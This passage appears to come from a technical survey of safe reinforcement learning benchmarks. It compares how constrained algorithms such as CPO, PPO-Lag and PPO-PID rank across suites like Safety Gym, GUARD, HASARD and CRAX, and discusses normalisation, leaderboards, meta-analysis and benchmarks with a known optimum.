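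In 2019, Ray and colleagues compared CPO with two multiplier methods on Safety Gym's 18 constrained tasks. They calculated a violation score for each final policy by dividing its excess over the limit by plain PPO's excess. A score of 0 means the policy met the limit, and 1 means it exceeded the limit by as much as PPO did.

| Method | Return (PPO = 1) | Violation, all tasks | Point | Car | Doggo |
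|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lag | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| TRPO-Lag | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 1.07 |

In both studies, multiplier methods usually finish close to the cost limit. The results for CPO differ. In the 2019 study, it earned far more return than competing methods but removed less than half of PPO's excess cost.

Ray and colleagues blame approximation errors for CPO's poor results on Safety Gym, and infer that its tasks are harder than the ones on which CPO had succeeded. At each update, CPO replaces the real constraint with a linear estimate that is accurate only near the current policy. Ji and colleagues also warn that CPO's approximations can occasionally lead to bad updates. CPO was less safe than plain PPO on Doggo, the most complex robot, which fits this explanation. The violation scores can't show whether denser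 hazards made CPO worse. CPO scored 0.76 on the easier constrained level and 0.43 on the level with more hazards, but the score divides CPO's excess over the safety limit by PPO's, and PPO's excess is larger on the harder level.

The missing failure predictor may also have caused CPO's 2019 failure. In 2017, "Constrained Policy Optimization" added the predicted chance of entering an unsafe state to the cost, so CPO usually constrained an overestimate of the danger. The paper's main comparison also plotted this inflated cost, except for the point robot on Gather. Without the predictor, CPO still came close to satisfying the true limit, so the predictor's absence explains the 2019 failure only if the predictor matters more on Safety Gym's tasks.

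Episode length is a weaker explanation. The point robot's episodes lasted 15 steps on Gather and at most 65 on Circle, compared with 1,000 in Safety Gym. But the humanoid's episodes also lasted 1,000 steps in 2017, and CPO kept it roughly within the limit.

GUARD provides a third, better-controlled comparison, because Zhao and colleagues built every method on the same TRPO code with networks of the same size. They tested nine robots on a goal-reaching task, first with eight stationary hazards and then with eight ghosts. TRPO-Lag had a lower cost than CPO in 16 of the 18 cases, while CPO had the higher return in 17. Neither method met the cost limit of zero. Zhao and colleagues used only two seeds, but the pattern is so regular that chance is unlikely to explain it.

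CPO's 2019 ranking therefore recurs on another suite, but not on every suite, so the Safety Gym results don't show that CPO breaks its limits in general. Gronauer found that CPO met the limit on most Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks, after separate tuning and without exploration noise. In SafePO, CPO's average cost on ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks was slightly lower than TRPO-Lag's.

### Different suites, different winners

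The criteria for judging methods differ between suites, so "best" has several meanings. The table counts only methods that use the cost in training.

| Suite | Methods | How its creators judge them | Leading methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym | 3 | Average violation near zero, then return and cost rate | TRPO-Lag, PPO-Lag |
| GUARD | 7 | Return, cost and cost rate relative to plain TRPO | TRPO-Lag for low cost, no clear leader for return |
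| Safety-Gymnasium (library comparison) | 4 | Return divided by cost | PPO-Lag |
| HASARD | 5 | Highest return within the limit | PPO-PID |
| CRAX | 7 | Highest return at a cost below 25 | P3O (8 wins of 24), FOCOPS (6) |

Much of the disagreement between rankings arises because the suites test different methods. GUARD and CRAX each cover seven constrained methods and have none in common, although TRPO-Lag and PPO-Lag are closely related. HASARD leaves out FOCOPS, which has the second-highest number of wins on CRAX, so PPO-PID was not compared with FOCOPS on HASARD.

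Rankings also depend on the criterion. On CRAX, PPO-Lag met the limit in 96% of cases, more often than any other method, but won only twice, far less often than P3O.

SafeOR-Gym is harder to place in such a ranking. Ramanujam and colleagues ran several OmniSafe algorithms on the suite's nine planning problems to find out how the algorithms fail. They found some tasks tractable and others beyond current methods. In some of the problems, an action can contain up to 272 numbers.

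"Unsafe" also means something different in SafeOR-Gym. In its factory-scheduling tasks, an agent may order a batch that needs more material than is in stock. The simulator reduces the order to a feasible size and adds a cost for the correction, so an agent could have a high cost because it keeps proposing impossible orders that never take effect. A method that is good at steering around hazards has no obvious advantage on these tasks.

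### A rank correlation between HASARD and CRAX

HASARD and CRAX are easier to compare because they share four constrained methods: PPO-Lag, PPO-PID, PPO-Sauté and P3O. They also share a first author and a training budget of 500 million steps. However, HASARD agents learn from images, while CRAX agents normally learn from sensor readings.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025) conclude in *HASARD* that PPO-PID is arguably the most effective method on that suite. The table gives their results on three tasks, averaged over five seeds, with costs in brackets. In Armament Burden, the agent carries weapons to a delivery zone and incurs cost by carrying too much. In Remedy Rush, it collects health items among poisonous ones, and in Collateral Damage, it fires rockets at enemies near neutral characters. The cost limits appear to be 50 on Armament Burden and 5 on the other two, judging by the costs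 at which the methods settle.

| Task and level | PPO-Lag | PPO-PID | PPO-Sauté | P3O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden 1 | 7.51 (52.41) | 8.99 (49.79) | 2.33 (32.87) | 8.60 (40.72) |
| Armament Burden 2 | 4.50 (53.50) | 5.50 (50.30) | 1.55 (30.47) | 5.33 (39.82) |
| Armament Burden 3 | 2.03 (31.89) | 2.78 (33.89) | 2.32 (37.68) | 2.61 (29.94) |
| Remedy Rush 1 | 36.37 (5.25) | 38.19 (4.90) | 20.50 (9.18) | 37.90 (4.78) |
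| Remedy Rush 2 | 28.75 (5.72) | 32.92 (5.15) | 3.72 (4.80) | 31.91 (4.85) |
| Remedy Rush 3 | 8.02 (9.74) | 13.51 (5.14) | 1.17 (3.50) | 14.29 (4.19) |
| Collateral Damage 1 | 29.09 (5.61) | 43.27 (5.03) | 26.08 (7.09) | 46.52 (5.97) |
| Collateral Damage 2 | 18.87 (5.61) | 27.23 (5.12) | 6.37 (3.21) | 27.41 (5.12) |
| Collateral Damage 3 | 12.22 (5.29) | 14.51 (4.97) | 2.74 (2.76) | 13.57 (4.12) |

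Neither paper compares the two suites, so this section uses their published results to rank the four methods from 1 to 4 on each task and level. Methods within the limit come first, in order of return, followed by the others in order of cost. On the first level of Armament Burden, for example, PPO-PID is first, P3O second and PPO-Sauté third. PPO-Lag is last because it broke the limit, even though its return was three times PPO-Sauté's.

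The "strict" columns below show the average of these ranks over the nine HASARD rows and over all 24 CRAX task-level combinations. In the "tolerant" columns, a method counts as safe if its cost is no more than 10% above the limit.

| Method | CRAX, strict | HASARD, strict | CRAX, tolerant | HASARD, tolerant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 1.92 | 1.83 | 1.58 | 1.89 |
| PPO-Lag | 2.15 | 3.67 | 2.48 | 3.33 |
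| PPO-PID | 2.48 | 1.83 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| PPO-Sauté | 3.46 | 2.67 | 3.50 | 3.56 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It takes every pair of methods and counts the pairs that both rankings put in the same order ($C$) and in opposite orders ($D$). For $n$ methods,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

A value of 1 means identical rankings, −1 means reversed rankings, and 0 means no overall agreement. Four methods make six pairs.

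Under the strict rule, both suites put P3O above PPO-Lag and PPO-Sauté, and PPO-PID above PPO-Sauté, so three pairs agree. Two pairs disagree, because PPO-Lag beats PPO-PID and PPO-Sauté on CRAX and loses to both on HASARD. P3O and PPO-PID tie on HASARD, so that pair counts for neither side:

$$\tau_{\text{strict}} = \frac{3 - 2}{6} \approx 0.17.$$

Under the tolerant rule, only P3O and PPO-PID swap places:

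$$\tau_{\text{tolerant}} = \frac{5 - 1}{6} \approx 0.67.$$

Changing the definition of "safe" by 10% therefore moves the rankings from almost no agreement to fairly good agreement, mostly because of PPO-Lag. It exceeded the limit in one of 24 cases on CRAX and in eight of nine on HASARD, but mostly by 5% to 14%.

Tomilin and colleagues write that PPO-PID "consistently meets the constraints" on HASARD. This claim also depends on some tolerance, because PPO-PID exceeded the limit in five of the nine rows, by at most 3%.

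Even the higher figure is weak evidence that rankings carry over. Four methods can finish in 24 orders, four of which would give a tau of at least 0.67, so two unrelated rankings would agree this well one time in six. Only a perfect match, which has about a 4% probability of occurring by chance, would be significant at the usual 5% level. With five methods, the rankings could disagree on one of the ten pairs, but not two, and still be significant.

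The two suites also use different code and may use different algorithms under the name P3O, and comparing more methods would not solve either problem. The CRAX paper describes P3O as using a penalty that grows when the agent breaks the limit, while the HASARD paper describes it as PPO with corrections for old data and a modified clipping rule.

Image inputs may explain some of the disagreement. Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lag, P3O and FOCOPS from camera images on three CRAX tasks. Every method earned less reward than it did from sensor readings, and the limit was harder to satisfy. PPO-Lag's small but frequent violations on HASARD are consistent with this.

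A direct test would run the same implementations, with comparable tuning, on two suites. The CRAX paper's check against Safety-Gymnasium used only PPO-Lag, so it produced no ranking to compare. OmniSafe already works with both Safety-Gymnasium and SafeOR-Gym, so those two suites are a practical place to start.

### Rankings within a suite

Algorithm rankings change as much within CRAX as they do between suites, which makes low agreement between suites less meaningful. The table divides the 24 comparisons into two groups, each with four tasks at three levels.

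| Method | Wins on Goal, Circle, Push and Reach | Wins on Velocity, Height, Pathway and Lift |
|---|---|---|
| FOCOPS | 6 | 0 |
| CRPO | 3 | 0 |
| P3O | 1 | 7 |
| All others | 2 | 5 |

FOCOPS lost the walking tasks by a wide margin. On the easiest level of Walker Pathway, it earned 877 to P3O's 9,137, and both stayed within the limit. P3O's overall lead of eight wins to six mostly reflects how many tasks of each kind the suite contains.

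Some wins also mean very little, though they count as much as any other. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, P3O won with a return of 0.1, while four other methods that met the limit scored 0.0. None of the five had learned to walk usefully with four feet off the ground.

GUARD's ranking changes with the robot, even though the task, hazards and code stay the same. The most striking case is TRPO-SL, whose safety layer uses a linear model to predict how each action will affect the next cost, then makes the smallest change to the action that should keep the robot safe. Among the seven constrained methods on the goal task with eight hazards, TRPO-SL had the lowest cost on two robots and the highest on five.

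| Robot | Plain TRPO's cost | TRPO-SL's cost | TRPO-SL's place among seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-joint arm | 23.9 | 0.5 | 1st |
| Drone | 1.7 | 0.2 | 1st |
| Six-joint arm | 15.0 | 14.2 | 7th |
| Walker | 9.8 | 12.7 | 7th |
| Ant | 8.0 | 46.0 | 7th |

The ant robot was almost six times as dangerous with the safety layer as with plain TRPO. Zhao and colleagues explain that the layer's linear model is accurate enough for simple robots but not for the ant, whose legs make the effect of an action highly nonlinear. This explanation is more useful than an average rank because it helps predict where else the method should fail.

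Kendall's tau measures how much the whole ranking changes. When the seven methods are ranked by cost, 11 of the 21 pairs are in the same order on the three-joint arm and the ant, and 10 are in opposite orders, giving a tau of 0.05. These two robots are an extreme pair, and other changes affect the ranking much less. Replacing the point robot's stationary hazards with ghosts reverses only two pairs, for a tau of 0.81.

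So some of the apparent disagreement between suites arises because algorithms rank differently on different kinds of task. A suite's average ranking poorly predicts how algorithms will rank on a new task with a very different robot or constraint, even if that task is from the same suite.

### Arguments by chain

Researchers can't run every older method, so they sometimes use earlier rankings to decide which to leave out. If one study found that B beats C, and a new method A beats B, they may assume that A also beats C. Agnihotri and colleagues argue this way in the e-COP paper when they omit a baseline that an earlier study had ranked lower on other tasks.

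Results from CRAX show how badly rankings can fail to carry over from one suite to another. Every policy in this table met the limit, and all the results come from the easiest level.

| Task | Better method | Worse method |
|---|---|---|
| Point Push | FOCOPS (64.3) | PPO-Lag (26.6) |
| Humanoid Velocity | PPO-Lag (2,443) | P3O (1,626) |
| Walker Pathway | P3O (9,137) | FOCOPS (877) |

P3O won on Walker Pathway, with ten times the reward of FOCOPS. Someone who knew only the results for Point Push and Humanoid Velocity might conclude that FOCOPS beats P3O, and so leave P3O out of an experiment on Walker Pathway.

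Inferring that A beats C because A beats B and B beats C is safer when every comparison uses the same tasks, but the inference still weakens with each added comparison. Suppose A beats B on 80% of tasks and B beats C on 80% of the same tasks. Each comparison fails on 20% of the tasks, so if the failures never overlap, both hold on only 60%. A is therefore certain to beat C on at least 60% of the tasks, but no more than that is guaranteed. If the comparisons use different tasks, they guarantee nothing about whether A beats C.

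CPO's history also shows the risk of using results from one suite to decide which baselines to omit on another. After 2017, a researcher could have cited CPO's results as a reason to skip multiplier methods, which turned out to be safer on Safety Gym. After 2019, a researcher could have cited the Safety Gym results as a reason to skip CPO on tasks like Gronauer's, where it did well. Omitting a baseline to save computing time is reasonable, but the paper's results then can't support any claim about that baseline.

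### What does recur?

The most consistent pattern across suites is that PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag reduce cost but also lose return. On Safety Gym, they earned 24% and 33% of plain PPO's return and almost eliminated violations. On GUARD's goal task with stationary hazards, TRPO-Lag had the best average rank for cost but averaged 61% of plain TRPO's return across the nine robots, compared with 93% for CPO. In SafePO's results on Safety-Gymnasium, PPO-Lag had the lowest cost and the lowest return of the four methods that Ji and colleagues compared.

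CRAX shows that PPO-Lag gives up more return to stay within the limit as tasks get harder. From the easiest level to the hardest, its return fell from 34.3 to 7.0 on Point Goal and from 100.2 to 18.5 on Reacher Reach, and it stayed within the limit throughout. P3O also stayed within the limit on the hardest level of Point Goal but earned 56.0, so meeting the limit did not require a return as low as PPO-Lag's.

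The evidence supports little more than the claim that PPO-Lag stays near its cost limit and tends to earn less return than the best alternative. HASARD supports the part about return more strongly than the part about compliance, since PPO-Lag earned less than PPO-PID and P3O in all nine rows, but its cost was usually slightly over the limit. The size of the shortfall in return is uncertain in every suite because better general settings can greatly raise PPO-Lag's return.

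PPO-PID's steadier control of cost also recurs across suites, at least during training. Stooke and colleagues found it on Safety Gym, and it also appears in the CRAX results. PPO-PID finished with a lower cost than PPO-Lag in eight of the nine HASARD rows. In the final CRAX results, however, PPO-PID exceeded the limit in five of the 24 cases and PPO-Lag in one. The damping effect of the added control terms seems to carry over better than PPO-PID's place in the rankings.

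Other generalisations are less reliable. Zhao and colleagues report that multiplier methods sacrifice more return on complex robots, and they note the same pattern in Safety Gym's results for the four-legged Doggo, where PPO-Lag and TRPO-Lag earned almost nothing. But on GUARD's goal task with stationary hazards, TRPO-Lag lost the most return on the two arms. It kept 30% of plain TRPO's return on the three-joint arm, which has three controls, compared with 59% on the ant, which has eight.

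FOCOPS's strengths reverse between suites. In the library comparison on Safety-Gymnasium, its original implementation did badly on navigation and well on the speed-limited tasks. On CRAX, it excelled at navigation but got only 4% of plain PPO's return on the easiest level of Humanoid Velocity. The CRAX experiments include only one speed-limited robot and use a different implementation, so they don't show that FOCOPS does badly on speed-limited tasks in general.

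Constraining an agent doesn't always lower its return. On the second level of CRAX's Point Goal, FOCOPS scored 73.3 within the cost limit, while plain PPO scored 30.0 at nearly four times the limit. On the second level of Armament Burden, PPO-PID scored 5.50 and plain PPO scored 4.24. An overloaded agent moves more slowly in that task, so ignoring the cost can also reduce the return. Plain PPO's score is therefore not a reliable upper bound on a safe agent's return.

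Advice about training may not carry over either. HASARD and CRAX both tested a curriculum, in which an agent practises on easier levels before the hardest one. In HASARD, the curriculum raised PPO-PID's return from 6.65 to 18.82 on Remedy Rush and from 11.46 to 15.32 on Collateral Damage, with the same total number of training steps. In CRAX, it improved every method tested except PPO-PID on Reacher Reach, and helped none of them on Point Goal.

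## What have efforts to standardise and pool results achieved?

Shifting rankings would be easier to interpret if everyone measured results the same way or if someone pooled the published numbers. The main attempt at a common procedure dates from the same time as Safety Gym.

### The 2019 protocol

Ray and colleagues record three numbers for each training run: the final policy's average return, its average episode cost, and the cost rate over the whole of training. A return of 20 may be excellent on one task and poor on another, so before averaging over tasks they compare each number with the result of a reference agent, plain PPO. If PPO finishes task $E$ with return $J_R^E$, episode cost $J_C^E$ and cost rate $\rho_c^E$, another agent's scores are

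$$\bar{J}_R = \frac{J_R}{J_R^E}, \qquad \bar{M}_C = \frac{\max(0,\, J_C - d)}{\max(\epsilon,\, J_C^E - d)}, \qquad \bar{\rho}_c = \frac{\rho_c}{\rho_c^E}.$$

The middle score is the violation score, and the tiny constant $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ prevents division by zero. Here is one line of the calculation, with invented results and a limit of 25:

| | Return | Episode cost | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
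| Plain PPO | 20 | 65 | 0.070 |
| Constrained agent | 9 | 29 | 0.035 |
| Score | 9/20 = 0.45 | (29 − 25)/(65 − 25) = 0.10 | 0.035/0.070 = 0.50 |

The constrained agent earns 45% of PPO's return, exceeds the limit by a tenth as much, and was unsafe half as often during training.

Ray and colleagues first require an average violation score of about zero when comparing two algorithms. One algorithm then beats another only if it has a higher return and a lower cost rate. This rule is cautious and often produces no winner. Over all 18 constrained tasks, TRPO-Lag earned more return than PPO-Lag but had a higher cost rate, so neither beat the other.

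On the six tasks that Ray and colleagues recommend for smaller budgets, however, TRPO-Lag ranks higher, with a cost rate of 0.322 against 0.323. These tasks are also easier on average, since four of them use the simple Point robot and only one comes from the hardest level. TRPO-Lag earned 57% of PPO's return on them, compared with 33% on all 18. Two laboratories could therefore follow the protocol and reach different conclusions, depending on whether they ran six tasks or all 18.

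The violation score also fails on tasks where the limit doesn't bind. On the easiest level of CRAX's Humanoid Height, plain PPO has a cost of 20.2, so the divisor would be one millionth, and a policy with a cost of 26 would get a violation score of a million.

### How much of the protocol survived?

There seems to be no survey of how many papers kept the three measures. Among the suites published in 2023, GUARD kept all three measures, but the SafePO results tables for Safety-Gymnasium give only return and cost.

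Five papers from 2025 and 2026 give a rough idea of later practice: HASARD, CRAX, *CSPO*, the return-cost frontier study by Spoor and colleagues, and the ten-seed study by Yun and colleagues. The main comparisons in HASARD, CRAX and the frontier study use the return and cost of trained policies. Yun and colleagues also test trained policies, but they count safe episodes. *CSPO* examines final performance and constraint satisfaction, as well as how quickly the agent returns within the limit after breaking it. CRAX also measures safety during training, but it uses cumulative violation instead of cost rate, and only for four methods at the easiest level.

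Five hand-picked papers can't show what percentage of papers report each metric, but they suggest that final return and some measure of final safety have become standard, while cost rate has not. Ray and colleagues called their choice of cost rate "nonobvious and potentially controversial". Cost rate can't be calculated from final cost, so if a paper omits it, anyone who wants to compare the new method's training safety with the 2019 baselines needs the full training log or has to train the method again.

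### What SafePO and OmniSafe fix

Shared code is a more practical kind of standard. SafePO and OmniSafe come from overlapping teams at Peking University. SafePO keeps each algorithm in its own file, and Ji and colleagues checked the files line by line against well-known open-source versions where these existed.

OmniSafe is larger. In 2023, Ji and colleagues listed 33 algorithms in it, including some that learn a model of the world and some that learn from recorded data. An adapter sits between the learning code and the task, so a user can turn an ordinary CMDP into the version that PPO-Sauté uses by swapping only the adapter.

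Both libraries fill a gap left by Safety Starter Agents, OpenAI's code from 2019. OpenAI didn't maintain it after release, and it depends on a version of TensorFlow that has been obsolete for years, which limits its use as a standard implementation.

The libraries standardise the code, the interface to the tasks and the default settings, but leave the cost limit, the choice of tasks and the training budget to the user. The new method in *SB-TRPO*, for example, runs inside SafePO, so it shares training code with its rivals, which removes one source of unfairness. But in the paper's reproduction instructions, the example command for a large comparison sets a cost limit of 0 and a budget of 20 million steps, whereas Ji and colleagues used a limit of 25 and 10 million steps for most robots. Two papers could therefore both report results for "PPO-Lag from SafePO" on the same Hopper task but be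 solving different problems because their cost limits differ.

Libraries also change. Ramanujam and colleagues ran eight OmniSafe algorithms on their planning problems, including a version of SAC with a PID-controlled multiplier that is not on the 2023 list. So citing OmniSafe without a version number doesn't identify which code was used.

As a check on OmniSafe, its developers compared its ordinary algorithms, which ignore cost, with those in two established libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. PPO's average returns on two of the tasks were:

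| Task | OmniSafe | Tianshou | Stable-Baselines3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Velocity | 4,296 | 2,607 | 1,781 |
| HalfCheetah Velocity | 3,507 | 6,299 | 5,075 |

The developers say this gives them confidence in OmniSafe. It suggests the basic learning code works, but the three libraries disagree too much for any of them to be treated as correct. The comparison also can't test how OmniSafe handles cost, which the developers check separately against results in the original papers.

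GUARD and CRAX use neither SafePO nor OmniSafe. Zhao and colleagues wanted all the methods in GUARD to share one version of TRPO, and Tomilin and colleagues needed learning code for CRAX that runs on a GPU alongside the simulator. Both reasons are good, but PPO-Lag now has at least four implementations, in OpenAI's code, SafePO, OmniSafe and CRAX.

### Dividing by a reference agent

Like the 2019 protocol, GUARD divides each score by a reference agent's, but its reference is plain TRPO. The cost and cost rate are simple ratios. Zhao and colleagues cap the return ratio at 1, so an algorithm gets no credit for earning more than TRPO. If any return in an experiment is negative, they shift all the returns upwards.

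The shift makes a method's score depend on the other methods in the experiment. Suppose TRPO has a return of 10 and method A has a return of 5, so A scores 0.50. If we add a third method with a return of −5, and the shift adds 5 to every return, A's score rises to 10/15, or 0.67, although A hasn't changed.

The choice of reference can also determine which method has the best average. One example from the SafePO results involves TRPO-Lag and RCPO, another multiplier method. The first two columns of scores below use plain PPO as the reference, as Ji and colleagues did. The last column divides TRPO-Lag's return by RCPO's.

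| Task | RCPO (PPO = 1) | TRPO-Lag (PPO = 1) | TRPO-Lag (RCPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Button | 0.12 | 0.27 | 2.25 |
| Point Circle | 1.66 | 1.67 | 1.01 |
| Point Goal | 0.53 | 0.72 | 1.36 |
| Point Push | 5.30 | 0.85 | 0.16 |
| **Average** | **1.90** | **0.88** | **1.19** |

RCPO's average return is more than twice TRPO-Lag's when PPO is the reference, but TRPO-Lag is 19% ahead when the same training runs are compared with RCPO as the reference. PPO learned very little on Point Push, so dividing by its return turns RCPO's modest score there into 5.30, which outweighs the other three tasks. GUARD's cap would reduce that 5.30 to 1 and put TRPO-Lag ahead, by 0.71 to 0.66.

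Even with many tasks, the ranking of algorithms can still depend on which tasks are included. In the SafePO results, RCPO averages 0.78 over all 20 navigation tasks, compared with 0.64 for TRPO-Lag. Excluding Point Push reverses their order, with RCPO averaging 0.55 and TRPO-Lag 0.63.

A geometric mean, which multiplies the ratios and takes a root, would give the same order for any reference. But it doesn't work with negative returns, and both methods have one on Car Button. Jordan and colleagues propose a more elaborate solution. They use every algorithm as a reference in turn, and weight the tasks and references to be as unfavourable as possible to whichever algorithm is ahead. No algorithm can then come first just because the weights happen to suit it. However, the results are less certain. With 100 seeds, the confidence intervals were about a fifth wider than with equal weights.

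The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw returns and costs next to the normalised scores, so that readers can normalise the results against a different reference.

### Can anyone pool the published results?

*Distilling Information from a Flood* (2018) proposed that machine learning adopt meta-analysis, medicine's standard way of combining studies, and noted that the practice had not become common in the field. A brief search found no formal meta-analysis of safe RL and no study devoted to replicating earlier safe RL results. The closest substitutes are the large experiments published with new benchmark suites, in which the suites' creators rerun older methods from scratch. Zhao and colleagues also point out where their findings agree with earlier papers, but they do not systematically count agreements and disagreements.

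A basic meta-analysis takes the difference $\delta_i$ between two methods in each study and weights it by how precisely the study measured it:

$$\hat{\delta} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\delta_i}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \frac{1}{\text{SE}_i^2}.$$

Suppose one paper finds that A beats B by 4 points, with a standard error of 1, and another finds that B beats A by 2 points, with a standard error of 4. The weights are 1 and 1/16, so the pooled estimate is a lead of 3.6 points for A. A plain average would give A a lead of 1 point.

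Many safe RL papers don't provide the numbers for this calculation. The summary tables for Safety Gym and SafePO give averages without any measure of spread. According to *Benchmarking Safety Performance in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the vast majority of published safe RL results don't account for the uncertainty from having few training runs. Counting how many papers favour each method is still possible, but it would give a lead of 0.1 from two seeds the same weight as a lead of 100 from twenty.

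Differing limits are harder to correct for. A's lead over B at a limit of 0 is a different measurement from its lead at a limit of 25, and an average of the two doesn't show how the methods compare at either limit. If more papers tested several limits, as DSRL does and as Spoor and colleagues recommend, an analyst could compare results at the same limit.

Even averages with error bars don't show how return and cost are linked within each run. Suppose a method's first run earns 30 at a cost of 40, and its second earns 10 at a cost of 5. The average return is 20 and the average cost is 22.5, which looks good under a cost limit of 25, but the only policy within the limit earned 10. Per-seed results would show this, and a file covering eight methods on eight tasks with ten seeds needs only 640 rows. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends releasing results for each seed and each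 episode so that others can reanalyse them. Ji and colleagues say they provide all the metadata from the SafePO experiments, which would be a natural place to start.

A meta-analyst would also have to account for selection, because papers that introduce a method nearly always report that it wins. Comparisons between two older methods in such papers are probably more trustworthy, since the researchers have little stake in which does better, though both methods may still be badly tuned. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025), a survey, recommends reporting the range of settings searched, the severity of violations and the variation between seeds. With that information, an analyst could at least exclude comparisons with untuned baselines.

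### Leaderboards and a competition

Leaderboards collect results automatically, but they can get safe RL backwards. Wizwand's *Safe Reinforcement Learning on SafetyPointGoal2 v0* lists five methods in order of return:

| Place | Method | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | TRPO | 15.58 | 164.14 |
| 2 | PPO | 13.26 | 167.46 |
| 3 | TRPO-Lag | 2.37 | 89.04 |
| 4 | PPO-Lag | 2.24 | 54.10 |
| 5 | PPO-FAB | −1.12 | 24.32 |

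The top two methods ignore safety. At the usual limit of 25, only the last-place method is feasible, so the rule that Ray and colleagues proposed would rank it first. All five entries are dated April 2026, so the page may reproduce a single paper's table.

Wizwand's *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Bullet Safety Gym*, which covers offline methods, has the same flaw. BCQ-Lag ranks first with a normalised cost of 3.11, although anything above 1 normally breaks the limit. The highest-ranked method with a cost below 1 is third. Two pages from one website don't show that every leaderboard works like this, and the flaw is easy to fix by removing or demoting the methods that break the limit, then sorting by return.

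Competitions avoid the problem of badly tuned rivals because each team tunes its own entry. Dynamic Systems Lab's *IROS 2022 Safe Robot Learning Competition*, held online during a robotics conference, aimed to give control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers a common forum for comparing their methods, since the two groups usually start from different assumptions. Its organisers also wanted to learn what stops the best methods from working on real robots, as they explain in *A Remote Sim2real Aerial Competition* (2023). But a competition's results depend on the teams' skill as well as their algorithms, so a skilled team can win with an ordinary method.

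### More seeds or narrower questions?

Researchers disagree about what would help most. Tomilin and colleagues see slow simulation as the bottleneck. They hope CRAX will make large studies routine, because a fast simulator lets a small group run more seeds and tasks and tune every method properly.

Jordan and colleagues doubt that benchmarking can ever be both rigorous and computationally practical, because reliable rankings may need hundreds of seeds per task and researchers keep moving to more demanding tasks. They add that a benchmark shows which algorithm worked well but not why. They want controlled experiments on specific questions to become a main method of research, and benchmarks to be used to check that an idea still works in other settings.

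Jordan and colleagues' own example concerns exploration. An agent moves through a grid of four rooms, with a reward of 5 at a goal 10 steps away and 10 at another goal 17 steps away. Some methods encourage exploration by adding a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions, while others restart the agent in places it has rarely visited. They asked whether these methods improve the agent's behaviour everywhere or only along its usual routes. The grid is small enough to calculate the best possible value of every position, so they could measure how far each agent was from it. Over 100 runs, the restart methods improved behaviour across more of the grid. None of the methods came close to the best values, which raised a new question about the learning rate.

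One objection is that a result from a grid may not hold for a walking robot. Jordan and colleagues accept this, which is why they keep benchmarks as a check. Another is that an engineer choosing an algorithm needs to know which one performs best, whatever the reason.

The two remedies work well together. The CRAX finding about PPO's clipping range, for example, came from a controlled experiment that a fast simulator made practical.

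GUARD's shared TRPO code also lets researchers isolate the effect of individual parts of an algorithm. PCPO, for example, is CPO with an extra step that moves each updated policy back towards the constraint. Zhao and colleagues found that this step made the drone much safer but reduced its reward, and often made other robots slightly less safe. TRPO-FAC replaces TRPO-Lag's single multiplier with a network that sets one for each state. This kept rewards steadier but raised costs, especially on the Swimmer and the Ant. These findings are tentative because each result used only two seeds, but they are more useful than a ranking to somebody designing a new algorithm.

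### Tasks with a known best answer

The policy that wins a benchmark may still be far from the best possible one. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) build tasks for which they know the best policy in advance. They first choose a policy and the value of each state under it, then design a task for which that policy is optimal. They use "cost" to mean the single quantity that the agent tries to minimise, which is reward with the sign reversed.

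Here is a small example of the idea. The state is a number $s$, an action $a$ moves it to $s + a$, and each step costs $\frac{1}{2}s^2 + a^2$. The intended answer is the action $a = -s/2$, with a lowest possible total cost of $s^2$ from state $s$. To check it, take any action, add the lowest possible cost from the next state, and subtract the claimed optimum:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}s^2 + a^2 + (s+a)^2 - s^2 = 2\left(a + \tfrac{s}{2}\right)^2.$$

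This is never negative and is zero only for the intended action, so the answer is correct. From $s = 4$, the lowest possible total is 16. An agent that jumps straight to zero gets a total of 8 + 16 = 24, which is 8 more than necessary, and we know this without training a second agent.

Ouerdane and colleagues applied the method to simulated arms, vehicles and quadrotors. The ranking of algorithms still changed with the kind of task. PPO did best on the vehicle tasks, but on tasks where the best action changes abruptly, SAC and DDPG led and PPO did much worse. Knowing the optimum lets researchers measure how far each algorithm falls short on a given task, but it doesn't make the ranking carry over to other tasks. Ouerdane and colleagues also warn that success on constructed tasks doesn't show that an algorithm is ready for deployment.

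Their framework has no separate safety cost or limit, so it doesn't yet cover constrained reinforcement learning, but a simple extension looks possible. In the example above, let the reward be $-\frac{1}{2}s^2$ and the safety cost be $a^2$, as if large movements overheated a motor. Starting from 4, the best policy has a total safety cost of 16/3 and a return of −32/3. If the cost limit is 16/3, a policy that met it and earned a higher return would have a combined total below the minimum of 16, so −32/3 is the highest return that any safe policy can achieve. Doing the same for a robot that bumps into randomly placed obstacles would be much harder.
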